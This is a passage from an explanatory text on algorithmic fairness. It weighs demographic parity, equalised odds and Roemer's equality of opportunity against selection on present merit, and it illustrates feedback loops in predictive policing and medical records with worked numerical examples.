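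1. The groups had equal potential at birth.
2. Circumstances since then have given them unequal abilities.
3. Those circumstances were unjust.
4. People should not lose out because of injustices for which they are not responsible.
5. Decisions should therefore favour both groups at the same rate.

This is why accurate records do not settle whether hiring is fair. A company that hires apprentices on skill alone carries the schools' injustice into the next stage of people's lives, because the apprentices gain experience and the applicants it rejects do not.

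The first premise is sometimes false. For example, an inherited disease can be more common in a population that descends from a small number of founders. Whether the third is true depends on the theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not affect them and that the institutions behind them do as much as possible for the worst off. Others hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice to other children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures. These theories can still agree about particular cases. Hertweck and colleagues suggest that both luck egalitarians and Rawls would find American society very unjust.

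The conclusion can fail even when all four premises are true. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a painful congenital disorder that pollution makes more likely. Discrimination has left mothers in a "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child migraines, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 green children and 10 of 1,000 "orange" children would develop it. Treating those 30 violates demographic parity. Treating 15 in each group would satisfy parity but leave five green children with the disorder and give five healthy orange children migraines. This would make nobody better off, so nobody has a complaint against treating the 30 children the test identifies.

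Their other example involves no injustice. After a flood, a rescue service sends drones wherever they will save the most people, which is usually the crowded city. Most orange people live there and most green people live in the suburbs, so an orange person is ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues think the chances should be more equal, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. They admit that this example is less conclusive, since equal chances would save fewer people, and they would accept a compromise between the two aims.

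In both cases, what a decision does for people matters more than how the gap arose. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) therefore adds each decision's benefit or harm to the framework. A job interview benefits any sufficiently qualified candidate, so interviewing groups at equal rates benefits them roughly equally. Treatment with severe side effects benefits only people who are ill, and a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. The argument from unjust causes is therefore convincing for interviews, weaker for loans and wrong for the treatment. How convincing it is for the apprenticeships depends largely on whether the 50 unqualified people could catch up on the job.

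### How the choice of construct leads to a criterion

Yeom and Tschantz start from a narrower problem, *disparity amplification*, which occurs when the gap between groups in rates of positive decisions exceeds the gap in the true outcome. In their account, a belief about the construct supports a fairness criterion if every classifier that meets the criterion avoids amplification, and if a perfectly accurate classifier meets the criterion.

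Demographic parity satisfies both conditions if the groups are equal in the construct, and equalised odds satisfies them if the records are accurate. Hiring the qualified applicants, 300 from one group and 200 from the other, produces a gap of ten points, the same as the true gap. Demographic parity would also avoid amplification here, but it rules out this perfectly accurate choice.

Equal predictive values do not prevent amplification under any belief about the construct. Take this classifier, in two groups of 1,000:

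| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 950 | 50 |
| People flagged who have the outcome | 475 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
| People not flagged who have the outcome | 20 of 50 (40%) | 380 of 950 (40%) |
| True rate | 49.5% | 40.5% |

Being flagged means the same thing in both groups, as does not being flagged, but the classifier turns a true gap of 9 points between the groups into a gap of 90 points in decisions.

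Avoiding amplification does not make a classifier fair either. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a classifier is right about everyone in group *a* and wrong about everyone in group *b*. It accepts half of each group, so it does not amplify any difference between them.

Yeom and Tschantz's theorems help to explain why people who agree about what discrimination is can disagree about how to test for it. In the apprenticeship case, if the construct is skill at the time of application, the records are accurate and equalised odds is the matching criterion. If it is the skill applicants would have had with equal schooling, the groups may be equal, and the matching criterion is demographic parity. The theorems do not resolve the moral dispute over the apprenticeships, because they give the company no reason to choose one construct over the other.

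### Circumstances and effort

Roemer (2002) offers such a reason in *Equality of opportunity*. He divides the causes of a person's success into three kinds: *circumstances*, for which society does not hold the person responsible; *effort*, for which it does; and public policy. Opportunities are equal when success depends only on effort.

The difficulty is that circumstances also affect effort. Children whose parents left school early tend to leave early themselves. Roemer deals with this in four steps:

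1. Society lists the circumstances that it considers beyond people's control.
2. Analysts sort people into *types*, each made up of people with the same circumstances.
3. They measure a person's effort by rank within the type.
4. Policymakers try to equalise the results of people who have the same rank in different types.

In an essay for Boston Review, Roemer imagines that the typical 60-year-old white female professor has smoked for 8 years and the typical 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30. Half of each type has smoked less, so Roemer considers the two equally responsible for their smoking. If either gets lung cancer, he thinks the public should pay for treatment to the same extent.

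Applied to hiring, this measure of effort leads to demographic parity between types, since an employer who hires everyone in the top fifth of their type hires 20% of each type. The measure also can't rank one type as less hard-working than another, because ranks have the same distribution in every type. Roemer justifies this by arguing that the distribution of effort is a characteristic of the type, and nobody chooses their type. A critic could reply that evidence should decide whether types differ in effort, whereas this measure rules out such differences by definition.

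Roemer's own calculations are about resources rather than selection. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts asked how the United States should have divided school spending in the late 1960s to equalise young men's opportunities to earn. The budget was about $2,500 per pupil.

| Schooling of the more educated parent | Spending per pupil that would have equalised opportunities |
|---|---|
| 8 years or less | $5,360 |
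| Between 8 and 12 years | $3,620 |
| 12 years | $1,880 |
| More than 12 years | $1,110 |

Average wages would have been 2.6% higher than with equal spending, but Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen only from 38.1% to 35.3%. When Betts and Roemer included race in the types, the recommended amounts ranged from $679 for white pupils with well-educated parents to $16,260 for Black pupils whose parents had more than ten years of schooling. Average wages would then have been about 2% lower than with equal spending.

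The amounts differ so much mainly because school spending had little measured effect on later wages. The estimate of that effect is uncertain, and the amounts depend on it. If it is right, changing people's circumstances through school budgets is expensive.

Equalising resources can be compatible with hiring on skill. Roemer (1998) describes two principles of equal opportunity. One supports extra education for disadvantaged children, so that more of them can qualify for jobs. The other forbids counting race or sex for or against a candidate when they are irrelevant to the work. Under these principles, the government could pay for the mathematics course and the company could hire on skill.

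### The case for present merit or risk

The opposing view is that a decision should depend on what people can do now or the risk they pose now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes the market version of this ideal, under which a firm chooses the people who will best advance its legitimate economic goals. Applicants with equal qualifications then have equal claims, even if those qualifications are more common in one group.

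A good reason for this view is that other people depend on the decision. Patients need a surgeon who can operate safely today, whatever another candidate might have become with better schooling. Correcting for past injustice can also harm people who did not cause it, such as the 50 qualified members of group *a* who lose a place under demographic parity. Some of them may be poor themselves. Group membership is also only a rough guide to disadvantage, so some of the extra places could go to members of group *b* who attended excellent schools.

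American law gives this view some support. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an employer discriminated unlawfully when it threw out the results of a genuine job-related test because performance differed by race.

But supporters of present merit cannot always ignore history. As Roemer and Trannoy (2013) describe in *Equality of opportunity*, the philosopher Robert Nozick rejected equality as a goal and held that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. In his theory, unequal wealth is just if its history is free of robbery, extortion and slavery. The theory therefore gives a reason to object to the present distribution when a group's ancestors were enslaved or dispossessed.

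Roemer concedes that libertarians may be coherent in holding that people deserve to benefit from their talents and from what their parents give them. But he argues that they cannot also claim to support equal opportunity, because people's success would still be largely predictable from things they do not control.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) suggests that people who attribute gaps to social structures tend to prefer similar outcomes for groups, while those who attribute them to individual choices tend to prefer similar treatment for similarly qualified people. Research on how schools affect skills could bring the two sides closer.

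The case for selecting on present merit is most convincing when mistakes endanger others and an earlier intervention is possible, as with surgeons. It is weaker for apprenticeships and university places, which create the skills that later employers reward. If every institution selects on present skill and leaves the correction to an earlier one, people who have already left school get no help.

### Unequal schooling in a test score

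Poor schooling can change both the construct and the record. Suppose it lowers group *b*'s average score on a mathematics test by 40 points. Pupils lose 30 points because nobody taught them some of the material, and 10 because they have never practised working under a time limit. If a college wants to know how much mathematics applicants can do, the 30 points are a real difference and the 10 are a recording error, although the same schools caused both. An untimed test would remove the error. If the course requires students to work quickly, all 40 points are a real difference.

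A college can check the test against students' later coursework. If the test had only random error, group *b*'s students would do slightly worse in their courses than others with the same score. If they do better, the test probably understates their ability, unless the college has given them extra help.

### Decisions that change the true outcome

In the earlier health authority example, each group has 300 cases of diabetes, and doctors diagnose 90% of cases in group *a* and 60% in group *b*. Suppose doctors treat everyone they diagnose, and severe complications develop within five years in 10% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones.

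| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients with complications | 27 of 270 | 18 of 180 |
| Untreated patients with complications | 15 of 30 | 60 of 120 |
| All patients with complications | 42 | 78 |

The groups were equally ill at the start, and the doctors' errors existed only in the records. Five years later, group *b* is sicker. Accurate records of complications will show this gap, and correcting the old diagnoses will not make the patients healthier.

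A model that accurately predicts complications would now direct more care to group *b*, which would reduce the harm. In lending, an equally accurate model could increase the harm. Someone refused a bank loan may have to borrow at a higher rate and then default, and that real default justifies the next refusal. The effect of accurate prediction therefore depends on whether people at high risk receive help or lose an opportunity.

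### Arrests that lead to more arrests

Police patrols can distort the records even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records show 60 past arrests in district *a* and 40 in district *b*. The police send out ten patrols a month, and each patrol makes two arrests in either district.

| How the police assign patrols | New arrests per month, *a* and *b* | District *a*'s share of all recorded arrests after a year |
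|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past arrests | 12 and 8 | 60% |
| All to the district with more past arrests | 20 and 0 | 88% |

The original gap never closes under the first rule, and it grows under the second. In both cases, the new arrests seem to confirm that district *a* has more crime.

In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that if the police assign patrols in proportion to the crimes that earlier patrols discovered, a district with even slightly more crime eventually receives almost all the patrols. To correct this, they proposed recording each discovered crime only with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other district. In the example, 12 and 8 arrests become, on average, 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 recorded arrests, so the new data no longer favour either district.

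In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing tool, to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was about equally common across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols increase recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%, the algorithm predicted increasingly more crime there than elsewhere. This was a simulation, so it shows how patrols and predictions can reinforce each other, but not how any police force behaved.

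Chicago police kept a list of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in gun violence. In 2016 Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood found that people on the list were about as likely to be shot as similar people who were not on it, but 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a working draft, repeats an allegation that the police used the list to look for suspects. If so, the list helped produce the arrests. The people on it may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure.

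Patrols can affect the construct too. An arrest record can lead to job loss and make later crime more likely, while visible policing may deter it. An analyst who corrects only the arrest data would miss both effects.

### Does the language of data bias hide injustice?

A critic could object that treating every gap as a bias in the data encourages technical fixes for social problems. An analyst who assumes that the two groups of applicants are equally skilled can relabel 50 members of group *b* as qualified and report that the bias is gone. But relabeling does not improve the schools, and those 50 people start a job they have not been prepared for.

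The objection applies to methods that treat the hidden truth as a "fair label" with equal rates in every group, because the same equation then describes both a clerk's mistake and years of poor schooling. It also applies to Friedler and colleagues when they use one axiom both for groups that are equal and for groups that society should treat as equal.

The reply is that separating the construct model from the observation model prevents this confusion. Hertweck and colleagues relate their framework to a similar distinction by Mitchell and colleagues. *Statistical bias* is a mismatch between the world and the data, and *societal bias* is a mismatch between the world as it should be and the world as it is. Better records can remove statistical bias but not societal bias. Hertweck and colleagues add that unequal circumstances are not always unjust. For example, extra screening for a population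 with a high risk of inherited disease treats groups differently for a good reason.

This reply is correct, but a construct model can also hide injustice if it leaves out causes. An analyst who reports only that 30% of one group and 20% of the other are "truly" qualified may give the impression that the difference is natural. Adding people's circumstances, C, to the model makes the causes explicit:

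P(A, C, X, Y*) = P(A) × P(C | A) × P(X, Y* | A, C)

In the apprenticeship example, P(C | A) describes which schools each group attended, and the last factor describes how much people from those schools learned. When decisions affect later outcomes, the model also needs dates. The diagnoses that doctors missed in group *b* are recording errors in a model of the first year, but they are part of C in a model of the complications five years later.
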